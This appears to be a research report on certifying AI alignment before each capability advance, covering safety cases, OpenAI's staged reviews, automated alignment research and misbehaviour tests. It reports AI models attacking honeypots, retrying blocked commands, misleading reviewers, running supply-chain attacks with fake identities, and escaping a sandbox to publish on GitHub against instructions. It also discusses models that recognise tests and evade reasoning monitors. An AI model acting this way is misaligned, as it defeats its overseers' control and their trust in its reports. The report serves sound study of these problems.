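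Correlated errors can make the evidence for each generation's alignment look stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all indicate the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their character. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. If they share one mistaken assumption, all ten could miss it half the time. A certifier who overlooked this shared assumption might believe that a generation had a 99% chance of being aligned when the true figure was far lower.

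There is also little reason to expect the same chance of success at every generation. The objection from the first critical attempt is in effect that one generation in the chain differs from all the earlier ones, and that we can't infer its odds from their successes.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Experiments can test at least part of the second premise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether language models could help align themselves. In their August study, Chen and colleagues gave AI agents the more practical job of retraining a model to reduce a particular alignment failure.

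The ten target failures were sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model (the largest had about 7 billion parameters). Each agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one processor, and post its score for the others to see.

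The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

> share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% on a test would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers took the geometric mean of scores on three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. Agents could not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The researchers also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents, and audited the results with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations.

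Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method improved on the untrained model in the hidden test, and the selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Improvements from optimising for only one test did not generalise, which suggests that a certifier should want evidence from several different tests.

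Twenty-eight human researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for the human proposals. That contrast is somewhat misleading because it compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Against the best human proposal on deception, Anthropic puts the agents' lead at 20%. The human researchers also had one attempt without revision, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results, which is perhaps more interesting for automation.

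A smaller experiment came closer to one generation aligning the next. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on a public capability index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which received the full alignment training, closed 72%.

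This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, but it falls well short of showing that the stronger model is aligned. The 65% was measured with the Petri audit, the same test Sonnet was optimising for, whereas in the main experiments Petri had served as an independent check. The early Opus model had already received some alignment-relevant training. Even the released version left 28% of the gap open, so nearly matching it shows only that the result was close to current practice. The study also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where Pachocki expects trouble.

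People had already decided what counted as a failure and how to measure it, so the study provides little evidence about failures that nobody has thought to test for or the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues consider most dangerous to automate. The report first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title sensibly drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

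The monitors flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported. The reviewer and the agents were the same model, Opus 4.8, so they may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A misaligned generation working on its successor might try much harder to avoid it.

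The same researchers suggest an experiment that would give more direct evidence of whether alignment carries over. It would involve training a forecaster on past generations to predict the failures of generation N+1 from what developers knew at generation N. If its predictions were accurate for generations it hadn't been trained on, a certifier would have some measured basis for reasoning from one model to the next.

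## What counts as adequate demonstration

The developer has to argue from test scores and monitoring logs to the conclusion that a generation is aligned, because this evidence does not establish it alone. Someone else has to be able to check the argument. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries present such arguments in a safety case, a practice that Feakins and colleagues date to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Before safety cases spread, regulators mostly checked whether a design followed set rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that such rules made developers examine the safety of the whole system.

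Reviewers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The verification rule has the same default, so a safety case is a natural format for the evidence required before each capability advance.

### Building a safety case

The developer first states a claim and its scope, meaning the exact system, its tools, who can use it and for what. The claim must be about an outcome, because a claim about process, such as "We tested the model with the best available methods", could be true of a dangerous model.

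The developer then divides the claim into sub-claims that together imply it, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports the sub-claim. It also lists the assumptions the argument depends on. Finally, it addresses rebuttals, which are reasons a sub-claim might be false even though the evidence for it is accurate. The reviewer has to count any rebuttal the developer cannot answer as remaining risk.

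Some sub-claims for an alignment case already exist. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four that the outside evaluator Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI. All four concern subversion, which means working covertly against the developer's intentions, and they make up the first four rows of the table below. This report adds the last two rows because a model can also overstep its authority openly, and because a model that does safety research has to produce work that people can judge.

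The skeleton case supports this claim: *generation n, with its present tools and access, is aligned well enough to help train a generation at most Δ more capable.*

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Rebuttal to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Reviews of training tasks and graders | Reviewers saw the tasks that shaped the model most | The model learned a strategy that no reviewer recognised as bad |
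| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Attempts by people and other models to provoke it | The model behaves at work as it does in tests | The model knew it was being tested |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Complete records of its work | The work offered real opportunities | The model is waiting for a better one |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Trials with planted examples | Real subversion resembles the planted kind | The model can plan without writing the plan down |
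| The model stays within its authority and reports honestly | Failure rates on long, ordinary tasks | Those tasks resemble the work of training *n*+1 | Some failures appear only in much longer runs |
| People can judge the model's safety research | Trials in which reviewers look for planted mistakes | Reviewers do as well on new questions | The model makes mistakes of a kind nobody looks for |

The sub-claims depend on each other. Clean records from internal use mean little unless the monitors would have caught an attempt to misbehave. If monitors catch half of all attempts, each independently, a model that has tried three times has a one in eight chance of going unnoticed. If the monitors always miss one kind of attempt, clean records provide no evidence about that kind.

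The hardest rebuttal to answer is that the model may be scheming but waiting to act, because such a model leaves the same records as an aligned one. The certifier would need other evidence, perhaps from the model's internal activity, or would have to accept the sub-claim with less confidence.

A safety case also expires. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* includes a buffer to cover a year of better tools and prompting, plus some additional training. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case.

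### OpenAI's September guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company describes documentation that amounts to a full safety case as an aspiration. It doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

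The technical guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor a model. To avoid rewarding bad behaviour, developers would use AI agents and human reviewers to find flawed training tasks, and adjust graders to penalise cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise tests, and to block further work if this reaches set levels. Graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions. For containment, developers would use partly trained models to attack the company's own barriers, and keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter.

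Operational rules come closer to the rebuttals in a safety case. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team has to look for weaknesses in the case and independently estimate the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to begin the procedure for pausing every affected run. 卜 reports that OpenAI was already implementing the guidelines internally.

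These are sensible rules, and the dissent report is probably the best of them, because a training team has an incentive to overlook weak points in its own argument. But most of the guidelines describe processes, so a developer could follow all of them and still lack an argument that the model is aligned. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a barrier stops it or the model abandons it. This is essential for the verification rule, because a blocked attempt suggests that the model is misaligned even though containment worked.

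The guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning. Their conditions for continuing a run would apply to a new model whether or not its predecessor was aligned.

### What each stage requires

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the reviews to a model's whole progress from training to release. A model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. Reviewers ask whether all the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach.

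During research, OpenAI evaluates a model's alignment but does not rely on the model being aligned. The model trains without live internet access, in restricted environments on virtual machines, and inside network barriers that cut off the entire cluster. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape this system or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. At this stage, reviewers therefore need good evidence of containment but can accept weaker evidence of alignment. The pause after September's breach of the network restrictions lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

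Internal deployment needs stronger evidence of alignment because employees can give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. IT之家 notes that OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, and that it watches especially for models that evade restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before it could go into wider internal use, as Lehane (2026) describes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

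In external deployment, people and organisations outside OpenAI use the model for purposes the company does not control. Safety then depends mostly on alignment and system-level controls, and the reviewers have to judge whether these are good enough for that wider access.

OpenAI's stages require more evidence of alignment as a model gains access, which makes sense for controlling the risk from that model. But the company could keep one generation in research because its alignment was doubtful and still begin training a more capable one behind equally good barriers. The verification rule would forbid that training until the earlier generation's alignment had been verified.

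On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a further proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models exceeded each set level of capability. At the first level, the criteria would focus on monitorability, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. This is close to the verification rule in form, but it replaces alignment with a property that is easier to measure. A certifier could approve a model because its monitors would probably notice misbehaviour, without concluding that the model would behave well. In the skeleton case, that would establish one row of the table. Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went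 far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, even a perfect alignment case would not justify an unlimited next step.

### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case and left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the system is retired. They identify hazards early, change the design to reduce them, and record why each decision was adequate. AI developers have mostly made their safety cases after development, when they test a finished model, find no serious problems, and conclude that they can release it.

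They compare AI models to aircraft engines. An engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the case for its safety. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions would include what to leave out of the training data, how to reward the model, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes its reasoning harder to read. Developers who start the safety case after training can no longer change these decisions.

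They also criticise the reasoning in some existing arguments. In one published example, the developer cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", in which a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Other critics have long made a similar complaint about safety cases in general. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges both that complaint and the shortage of empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

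AI researchers have some answers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* uses deployment as its main example but says a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. An earlier framework by Clymer and colleagues allows for something similar. Feakins and colleagues know of these remarks and consider them too brief. OpenAI's guidelines are a better answer because they extend the safety case to training itself, including the design of tasks and graders.

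A more fundamental reply is that the comparison with aircraft assumes knowledge that AI developers lack. Aerospace engineers can explain how a change in an engine's design affects its chance of failing. AI developers cannot predict nearly as precisely how changing the rewards in a training run will affect the model. Recording every decision would help investigators find the cause of a failure, but it could not give as much confidence in advance as it does in aviation. AI developers therefore have to rely more on testing the finished product than aircraft makers do, even if the engineers' criticism is otherwise correct.

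Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This only partly answers him, because a team that has to argue for safety will tend to look for supporting evidence, however early it starts. That is a good reason to have somebody else write the case against.

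If developers wrote a separate case for each generation after training it, then at every gate they would repeat the mistake the engineers criticized. It would be better to carry one case forward, so that the team planning generation *n*+1 starts with the hazards, failed assumptions and unanswered rebuttals from generation *n*.

### Trading false passes against false stops

Reviewers will make mistakes however well the developer writes the case. A stricter standard lets fewer misaligned generations through but holds back more that are adequately aligned, whereas better evidence can reduce both kinds of error.

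How much confidence to demand depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the generation is misaligned, *L* the harm from passing a misaligned one, and *D* the cost of holding back an aligned one. Opening the gate is better on average when

> *p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently *p* < *D* / (*L* + *D*).

If a false pass is 99 times as bad as a false stop, the certifier should allow the next advance only when *p*, the probability that the previous generation is misaligned, is below 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the limit is 0.1%. A false stop does less harm when the developer can soon return with better evidence, and much more when no such evidence is expected.

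The strictest standard would be a formal proof that the model satisfies a precise specification in every situation the specification covers. A misaligned model could then pass only if the specification or its assumptions about the world were wrong, but such mistakes could be serious, because nobody knows how to write "pursues what its users intend" as mathematics. At present, no frontier model could meet this standard, even if it were aligned. Formal proof is useful for smaller components, such as the software that isolates a model from the network, but not as a condition for allowing the next capability advance.

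Under a numerical risk ceiling, the developer has to show that the probability of some bad outcome is below a stated figure. As an illustration, *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats risk as unacceptable if a system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Testing could not come close to showing that a system meets this standard. If a system completes *N* independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*. A developer would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below one in 10,000 tasks, and about 30 million years of operation without a failure to show a rate below one in ten million years.

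A developer therefore has to estimate such figures by combining judgements. Suppose reviewers think there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that the safeguards fail if it is, and a 10% chance that such a failure causes a catastrophe. The overall risk is then one in 100,000, which is a hundred times the ceiling if the estimates cover a single year. None of the three estimates is easy to defend. The verification rule should apply the ceiling to the chance of misalignment alone, because otherwise good containment could make up for poor alignment.

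The certifier can make the ceiling as strict as they like, and so can explicitly choose how to trade false passes against false stops. But overconfident reviewers may produce a low number and then treat it as a measurement. If they reported their uncertainty honestly, they might be unable to say whether the figure was 0.5% or 5%, and a strict certifier would not allow the next advance.

A certifier could instead require each model to be no worse than the last. OpenAI seems to have applied something like this when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had regressed from its predecessor. This is practical because developers can run the same tests on both models, but it allows any flaws the earlier one had, including misalignment the tests do not detect. A more capable model can also do more harm even if it behaves badly at the same rate.

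Small declines can also accumulate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test tasks and its successor in 3%. With 1,000 tasks for each model, that difference will often look like chance. Ten such steps would raise the rate to 12%, yet reviewers might never have found a model clearly worse than its predecessor. Comparing each candidate with the best model so far would help, but if that model never misbehaved in testing, one minor failure could block an adequate successor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one measure, so the company evidently did not require a new model to match its predecessor on every measure.

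The remaining standard is to keep waiting only while waiting reduces risk enough to justify the delay.

| Standard | False passes | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Very few, if the specification is right | At present, every aligned model |
| Risk ceiling | Depends on the figure and on honest estimates | Many if the figure is low and the evidence uncertain |
| No worse than the last model | Many if the last model was misaligned or the tests are weak | Few, unless the last model scored unusually well |
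| Wait while delay is worthwhile | Many if safety research stalls | Few, because poor progress opens the gate |

A risk ceiling fits the rule best, with "no worse than the best model so far" as an additional minimum. Under a ceiling, reviewers must judge directly whether generation *n* is aligned enough and reveal how uncertain they are. Carlsmith considers it reasonable to demand safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and to make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the developer has met clear standards.

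### How long waiting is worthwhile

The value of delay can be worked out with a small model. Suppose that safe superintelligence would remove a background risk *h* that people otherwise face each year. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if developers build it now, and *d* the amount by which a year's delay would reduce that chance. The probability of a good outcome is 1 − *r* without the delay and (1 − *h*)(1 − *r* + *d*) with it. Waiting another year is better when

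> *d* > *h*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *h*).

For small risks, this means roughly that *d* has to be greater than *h*. Carlsmith's range comes from using two values for *h*. A further year is worthwhile if it removes about 0.75 percentage points of misalignment risk when *h* is an individual's risk of death (0.75%), or about 0.1 points when *h* is the risk of existential catastrophe from other causes (0.1%).

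Suppose the risk is 20% today and research halves it every year. The first year removes ten percentage points, which is more than enough to justify waiting. With the 0.75% figure, waiting stops being worthwhile after four years, when the risk is 1.25% and another year would remove only about 0.6 points. With the 0.1% figure, waiting stops being worthwhile after seven years, when the risk is about 0.16%.

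Now suppose the risk is still 20%, but research has almost stalled and removes only 0.05 points a year. Another year of waiting then fails the test on both figures, and the calculation favours going ahead with a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. That result depends on the assumption that research won't speed up. If researchers expected a breakthrough in three years that would remove five points, waiting for it would be worthwhile even if the first two years achieved very little. A certifier using this standard would have to look several years ahead, relying on forecasts of alignment research that are probably no better than the forecasts of risk.

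This standard gives a reason to proceed without having established that a model is aligned, and a developer who relied on it should say so openly. It is also awkward to apply to a single gate, because one modest step does not bring the benefits of superintelligence. A year's delay at the gate postpones those benefits by a year only if it pushes back the whole sequence. The delay may also improve the evidence at later gates, which would count in favour of waiting.

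The philosopher Nick Bostrom favors a shorter wait in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers the interests of people already alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without it everyone now living will die anyway. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

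Bostrom and Carlsmith differ on how long to wait mainly because they count different losses. Bostrom focuses on people alive today, for whom each year of delay means deaths that safe superintelligence might have prevented, and a chance of a much longer life can justify a large risk. Carlsmith also counts the loss of humanity's entire future. Ordinary deaths do not cause that loss, so the relevant background risk is the smaller figure of 0.1%, and much smaller improvements in safety justify another year of delay. Bostrom also prefers to pause near the end, when researchers can study the system they are about to deploy, whereas the verification rule would spread the waiting across every earlier generation.

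## Evidence from testing how models behave

The most direct way to look for misalignment is to give a model a chance to misbehave and see whether it does. Developers run several kinds of these tests, which differ mainly in how closely they resemble real work and how much harm a failure could do.

### How the tests work

In a scenario test, researchers build an artificial situation and score what the model does. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the final answer discloses this. Other tests put the model in realistic email, sales and messaging applications with ambiguous instructions, and count unauthorised purchases, data leaks and similar outcomes. Researchers can run a scenario thousands of times and change one detail at a time. But they can only test for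 failures they have thought of, and the model may detect that the scenario is artificial.

A honeypot is a scenario with a planted temptation, such as a security hole that would let the model cheat. It is useful for studying behaviour that rarely comes up by itself, but a temptation that is too convenient can look like a trap.

In a replay, researchers take the record of a task that someone gave to an earlier model, restore the files as they were, and have the new model take the next turn. Another model simulates the responses of outside tools. Because the requests are real, the failure rate should be closer to the rate in daily use. But replays can only cover the kinds of work that people gave to older models.

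Developers can also let a small group of employees use the model while monitoring what it does. This is the most realistic method because nothing has to be simulated, but a failure can do real damage.

### The GPT-6 Astra results

OpenAI built its honeypot test from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises in which a model proves success by retrieving a hidden "flag". The researchers chose some of the hardest exercises and hid a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure. One hiding place was an internal software registry with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Breaking into the registry took about as much effort as solving one of the easier exercises. A well-aligned model should leave the registry alone, even if its legitimate attempts keep failing.

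At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypots in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI has published slightly different figures for Sol, but always zero for Astra. The company reported 56% for Sol two days before the launch and 59.6% later in September, using a slightly updated version of the test. The 48% in the launch announcement probably comes from the same test under other settings.

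Another test used Auto-review, a safeguard in OpenAI's coding tool Codex in which a second model checks certain risky commands and can refuse to run them. Each run began just after a refusal. The tested model could stop or look for a safer method, but it failed if it retried much the same command or exploited a badly configured safeguard to get round the refusal. Sol failed in about 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying, and Astra failed in none. In the updated version, Sol failed in 7.3% of runs and Astra again failed in none.

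| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automatic refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace applications | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Drew a serious flag in a replayed task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

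The largest set of results came from replaying 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. A monitor graded each model's behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times at that level and Astra 34 times. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in a thousand. The monitor flagged neither model at level 4, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

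But the flags include only failures that the monitor detected. It relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's. If the monitor were 47% as likely to detect a serious failure by Astra as one by Sol, the two models' true failure rates would be equal. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, although it received fewer flags in total.

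### Whether the model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested could pass every test and still be misaligned.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. Such remarks appeared in 2.8% of Sol's runs and 9.6% of Astra's on the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, so something about the replays may have revealed that they were tests.

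Apollo Research found much higher rates in its own scenarios. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. In a scenario that simulated research on AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

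The true rates of recognition could be higher still, since a model may not write down everything it notices. In tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 remarked less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested. But both could tell tests from real use when researchers asked them directly. A model may therefore mention testing less often without being any worse at recognizing it.

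Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to tell whether alignment training works. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo in which researchers taught two models to reason about rules against scheming before acting. After the training, one of the models, o3, took covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. But rare, serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. If so, the lower rate could reflect better behaviour in tests and little change elsewhere.

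Replaying real tasks is one way to make tests harder to recognise. To check how realistic its replays were, OpenAI showed Sol the original and replayed versions of a task and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% that perfect imitation would produce. This is encouraging, but Astra may be better than Sol at spotting a replay. OpenAI also compared the two models after excluding every task in which either one mentioned a test. Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but the remaining tasks may include some that a model recognised as tests without saying so.

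Testing agents in a real environment avoids the problem of imitating one, but it can be dangerous. In an earlier set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents access to the open internet with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. The software developer Simon Willison reports that some of them attacked real targets. One submitted code containing hidden malicious instructions to a project, and another pretended to have reviewed it. Willison was not surprised by the attacks, given that setup, but he was surprised that AISI had not isolated the agents from the network.

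### Two readings of a fall to zero

OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date". The company's best argument is that the improvement appeared in situations it had not trained the model for. It built the refusal and warning tests after it finished training Astra. It developed the honeypot test after the attack on Hugging Face and did not create training tasks to imitate it. Training did penalise cheating in other tasks, so the zero on the honeypot test might mean that Astra had learned a general lesson.

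Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sees the sudden fall to zero as a possible warning. Earlier models often broke rules even when they were almost certain to be caught, which made their misalignment easy to find. A model that had learned to recognise when it was likely to be caught would stop misbehaving in those situations first. He would have counted a fall of 50% to 75% as good news, but he becomes more suspicious as the rate approaches zero. When Isaac King objected that Mowshowitz would have treated any number as bad news, he replied that a moderate fall matching the other evidence would have reassured him.

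Ryan Greenblatt raised the related worry that a developer that trains against each kind of cheating it detects might remove those behaviours but not their cause. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques that were in development long before the Hugging Face attack. He also acknowledged that evaluation awareness was a real problem for measuring alignment. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to emphasise that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

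Mowshowitz considers Astra far better behaved than Sol in everyday use, and Greenblatt guesses that Astra is better aligned overall. But both doubt that these tests reveal much about what Astra would do if the stakes were high and it expected to get away with misbehaving.

To find out which reading is right, researchers would have to vary what the model believes. They could plant the same temptation in many replayed tasks and change only the signs that the task is a test and the apparent chance of being caught. If Astra is better aligned, it should misbehave at about the same low rate in every version. If it has learned to spot tests, it should misbehave more often as the tests become harder to recognise. The temptations would have to differ from any the developer had trained it to resist, and somebody outside the company should choose them.

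Until someone runs such an experiment, the other GPT-6 models provide some evidence. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later in September, also never attacked the honeypots. GPT-6 Sol mentioned being tested about half as often as Astra in replayed tasks, and it was much worse at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Astra's lack of attacks therefore doesn't require a special talent for concealment. The three models' shared training is a simpler explanation, although it could have taught a general respect for boundaries or only an aversion to this kind of cheating.

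AISI tested Astra in a similar situation and got a very different result, which it published on 28 September 2026. The model faced a hard, fully simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack, Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and Astra did so in 29.2%. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. But it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

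Clearer instructions greatly reduced the number of attacks. The system card, published before AISI's post, reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra seems fairly good at obeying stated limits but less reliable at working out unstated ones. The results of the warning and workplace tests also fit this description.

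AISI's result is evidence against the claim that Astra has learned a general respect for its authorised scope. It also fits poorly with Mowshowitz's reading, because Astra often remarked that its surroundings might be simulated but attacked anyway. A model that recognises a test can behave worse if it concludes that nobody real will be hurt. That explanation would make AISI's result less alarming, but a model can be wrong about what is real. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their authority.

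The tests give a certifier good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to overstep in ordinary office and coding work, but weak evidence that it is aligned well enough to help build its successor. This problem appears to be growing, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, with mostly similar alignment scores. Zvi argues that similar scores then indicate that alignment is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading while the challenge grows.

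### What a clean result is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often a misaligned model would pass too. Suppose that, before a test, reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that aligned models pass 95% of the time. If *m* is the share of misaligned models that pass, the chance that a model is misaligned after passing is

> 0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8 × 0.95).

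In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models in this position, 800 are aligned, and 760 of those pass. If only 5% of the 200 misaligned models pass, 10 of the 770 models that pass are misaligned, so the chance that a passing model is misaligned falls from 20% to about 1%. If 60% of the misaligned models pass because they recognise the test, 120 of the 880 that pass are misaligned, and the chance is still about 14%. If 95% of them pass, the same rate as the aligned models, the reviewers learn nothing from the result and the chance stays at 20%.

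A certifier who wants the chance of misalignment below 1% would need a test that catches more than 96% of misaligned models. Nobody knows whether any existing test does. Researchers could estimate *m* by deliberately training misaligned models and counting how many pass the test. But these models might be easier to catch than one whose misalignment developed without anyone noticing.

Running the same test more often does not solve this problem. If a misaligned model has a 60% chance of passing each test regardless of how it did on the others, it would pass five out of five only about 8% of the time, and five passes would reduce the chance of misalignment from 20% to about 2.5%. But if 60% of misaligned models recognise this whole family of tests and pass every one, five passes provide little more evidence than one, and the chance stays at around 14%. Thousands of further honeypot runs would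 measure Astra's failure rate in that setting precisely, but they would not show how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test. A replay, a surprise test by an outside team or a month of ordinary use would add more evidence, because a model that can spot one kind of test may miss another.

A perfect score can even be evidence of misalignment. Suppose well-meaning models make occasional mistakes and get a perfect score only 30% of the time, while misaligned models that are careful around tests get one 60% of the time. A perfect score would then raise the chance of misalignment from 20% to 33%. These numbers suit a test with many ambiguous cases, where even a conscientious model would sometimes misjudge what it was allowed to do. They are less suited to the honeypot test, because a conscientious model would almost never break into a software registry to steal an answer. We would expect either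 kind of model to score zero on that test, so Astra's zero is weak evidence for or against misalignment.

### A model whose failures the tests missed

In 2026 OpenAI gave some employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how the model then misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

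In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox (the restricted environment meant to keep it off outside networks) and then published its work on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

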